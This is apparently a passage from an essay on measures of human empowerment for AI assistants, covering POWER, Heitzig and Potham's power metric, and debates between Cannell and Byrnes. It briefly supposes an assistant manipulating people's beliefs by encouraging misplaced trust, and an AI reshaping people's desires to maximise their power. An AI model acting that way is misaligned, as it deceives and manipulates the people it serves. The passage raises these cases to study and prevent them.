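The basic definition assumes that the agent knows how to achieve every goal. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some choice of ticket would win but it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win. They therefore define a second version that uses the behaviour the agent would actually choose for each goal. In their example, an environment has five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding a single action among an astronomical number. With uniformly random rewards, POWER is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that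 can reach the three easy states and 5/6 for one that knows how to reach all five. A designer could apply this version to the woman at the unlabelled door by modelling her as pressing at random.

### A measure that includes beliefs

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, built a goal-based measure specifically for AI systems that assist people. A goal *g* is a set of states, such as all final states in which a bedroom is warm. The human can reach at most one of these states in a single run, so the value V of a goal is the probability of attaining it. A person's power, in bits, is

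$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V^{e}_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

An exponent ζ above 1 gives extra weight to reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives a sum of 2, or 1 bit. If the person instead chooses between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in all, each outcome has a probability of 1/2 when the person aims for it, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits.

The superscript *e* marks the robot's own estimate of the person's chances. A separate estimate, marked *m*, represents how the person judges each action when deciding what to do:

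$$Q^{m}_h(s,g,a_h) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-h}\sim\mu_{-h}}\;\min_{a_r\in\mathcal{A}_r(s)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[U_h(s',g)+\gamma_h V^{m}_h(s',g)\big]$$

Here *a_h* is the person's action, and μ₋ₕ is what the person expects other people to do. U is 1 if the next state *s′* fulfils the goal and 0 otherwise, and γ_h is the person's discount factor. The minimum means that the person expects the robot to take the least helpful action *a_r* it has not ruled out. In the model, people act partly from habit and otherwise are more likely to choose actions that seem better to them. The robot then calculates how often such a person would attain each goal, given what it actually plans to do.

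One of Heitzig and Potham's examples involves two buttons and a robot that can do task A or task B. If the robot just does A, the person has 0 bits of power. If it secretly plans a response to each button, both buttons look equally bad to the person, who presses one at random. With ζ = 2, the sum is 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2, which gives the person −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a fully rational person can get either task and has 1 bit. The robot therefore has a reason to provide labels. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the pessimistic minimum to create this incentive, not because it is realistic.

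The main version still assumes that the person knows the true state of the world, so it covers uncertainty about the robot's plans but not about how an electrician wired a door. A second version covers this by making the person's estimates depend on a memory of everything they have observed. With ζ = 2 and a fully rational woman, the unlabelled door would score −1 bit and the labelled door 1 bit. This version handles the conditioning variable better than the assistants tested so far, although it assumes that people never forget.

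Their learning experiment used the main version. In a small grid where every open cell was a possible goal, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the person's way.

The measure also takes account of people's difficulty with long menus. If each of *k* options fulfils a different goal, Heitzig and Potham find that power is highest at about

$$k = \frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

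where β_h measures how reliably the person chooses well. With β_h = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about six options. An assistant maximising channel capacity would offer as many as it could.

The robot could still manipulate people's beliefs, however. If people would attain more of their goals by trusting one another more than the facts justify, the robot has a reason to encourage that misplaced trust. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the difference between how people expect others to behave and how the robot expects those others to behave.

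### Does a list of goals only move the problem?

If the world is deterministic and the person is fully rational, a list with one goal for each state gives the same score as empowerment over the state. Heitzig and Potham reject such lists as too specific, partly because the scores would behave badly when someone adds detail to the model.

Listing every conceivable goal doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose every possible set of final states counts as a goal, and the person can reach any of *k* states. The person can then attain every goal that includes at least one of those *k* states, which is 1 − 2^−k of all goals. That is 99.6% for eight fan speeds and 93.8% for four charities, so the choice of fan speed still scores higher. Somebody therefore has to leave goals out or weight them differently, which requires a judgment about what people want.

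Even so, moving the problem from sensors to goals has good reasons behind it. People can read and object to a list of goals more easily than a list of sensor settings. The list can include events that nobody will observe, such as the arrival of a donation. It also doesn't have to come from watching a particular person, since Heitzig and Potham hope to derive it from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have. The text used to train such a model probably describes many people who care which charity receives their money, and very few who care whether a fan runs at speed five or six. This approach still uses information about preferences, but those of people in general. It mainly disadvantages people with unusual goals, whose options the assistant may overlook.

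### Do different goals need the same means?

Cannell makes the much bolder claim that an AI system can serve people's values in the long run without a detailed model of them. The claim is based on *instrumental convergence*, AI safety researchers' term for the idea that very different final goals require similar means, such as health, knowledge and money. On this view, the more weight the system gives to the distant future, the closer a plan that maximises people's power comes to the plan that would best serve their values. Values also change over time in ways that are hard to predict, so errors in a model of them accumulate. If this is right, the exact list of goals matters little, because money and health would score well on almost any list.

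Critics replied that people want power in order to use it. In a comment on the essay, Charlie Steiner compared people's changing values to rivers that flow into the same ocean, where the water no longer shows which river it came from. An AI that optimizes only for a person's power would oppose using it up, and would favor turning the person into someone who wants power for its own sake. Another commenter gave examples of people who give up options on purpose: tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who let others tie them to a tree. Cannell answered that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want and that an AI should learn the short-term part from people, which is why the title includes the word "almost".

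The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes developed the objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). Byrnes distinguishes power from the things people want it for, such as friendship, beauty and fun. If automated contracts turned out to coordinate people better than friendship does, an AI maximising human power might introduce the contracts and remove people's desire for friendship. In a reply printed in Byrnes's post, Cannell suggested giving the AI a deadline. If its goal is to maximise people's power in 2048, it has no reason to influence how they use that power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that a stable goal like this would avoid this problem, but remained doubtful about the wider plan.

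The debate is mostly about superhuman AI and the distant future, but Cannell concedes that an AI giving short-term help would need to learn what people want. That concession matters more for the assistants researchers have built so far, which help with short-term tasks such as opening doors, moving boxes and completing lines of code.

The long-term claim is also stronger than the theorems behind it. Turner and colleagues prove their results for most permutations of rewards, assuming an optimal agent and an environment with certain symmetries. Their results also concern the ability to achieve goals, which can differ sharply from channel capacity. For example, the box that encrypts a person's actions has a very high capacity but is useful for almost nothing.

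### Whether there is a correct frame

A more general doubt is whether a correct set of variables exists for a rule to find. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame. On their account, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice. A stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it. Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees seems to have a goal if one describes that as its goal.

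The choice of boundary affects empowerment directly. If a man's phone counts as part of him, its readings are part of what he senses. If the assistant counts as part of him, everything it can do is within his power, so it can raise his score by becoming more capable. The condition about goals matters for learned features. Abel and colleagues cite the long-known result that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, so an observer needs extra assumptions to infer goals from actions.

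They describe their argument as purely philosophical, offer no formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. They call the necessary choices arbitrary, which seems too strong for assistance. Even if a measurement depends on the frame, some frames can be more suitable than others, and they mention usefulness as a possible basis for choosing. An assistant's purpose is to help a particular person, who, unlike a thermostat, can object to being measured in the wrong way.

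### Two people with the same senses

The following argument does not appear in this form in any of the works above. Anna and Maria live in identical flats. They have the same senses, know the same facts about their surroundings, and can perform the same actions with the same results. In each flat, an assistant can connect one of two control panels. The first controls the colour of the light, and the second controls which charity receives a monthly donation. Of these, Anna cares only about the light and Maria only about the donation, so the first panel is better for Anna and the second is better for Maria.

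No rule that chooses the outcome variable using only a person's senses, actions and surroundings can rank help correctly for both women. These facts are the same for Anna and Maria, so the rule chooses the same variable for both, and the assistant ranks the panels in the same order. That order is wrong for Maria if it puts the light first, wrong for Anna if it puts the donation first, and wrong for both if it ranks them equally. More accurate sensors and better estimates of empowerment wouldn't change this.

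The argument assumes that people can differ in what they care about while sharing everything else on the list. Such a difference probably must show up somewhere, perhaps in what the women did last year, what they would say if asked, or their brains. But an assistant that used this evidence would be inferring something about their preferences.

A rule could still be good on average. If nine people in ten were like Anna, an assistant that always connected the light would be right nine times in ten. But the designer would need a reason to expect that proportion, which is itself a fact about preferences. The assistant could also avoid the conflict by connecting a single panel that controls both the light and the donation, if one is available at no extra cost. Or it could ask each woman which panel she wants, which would resolve the conflict without a model of her other preferences. The argument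 also doesn't establish how often such conflicts arise. If a heavy box blocked the hallway in both flats, moving it would probably help Anna and Maria equally.
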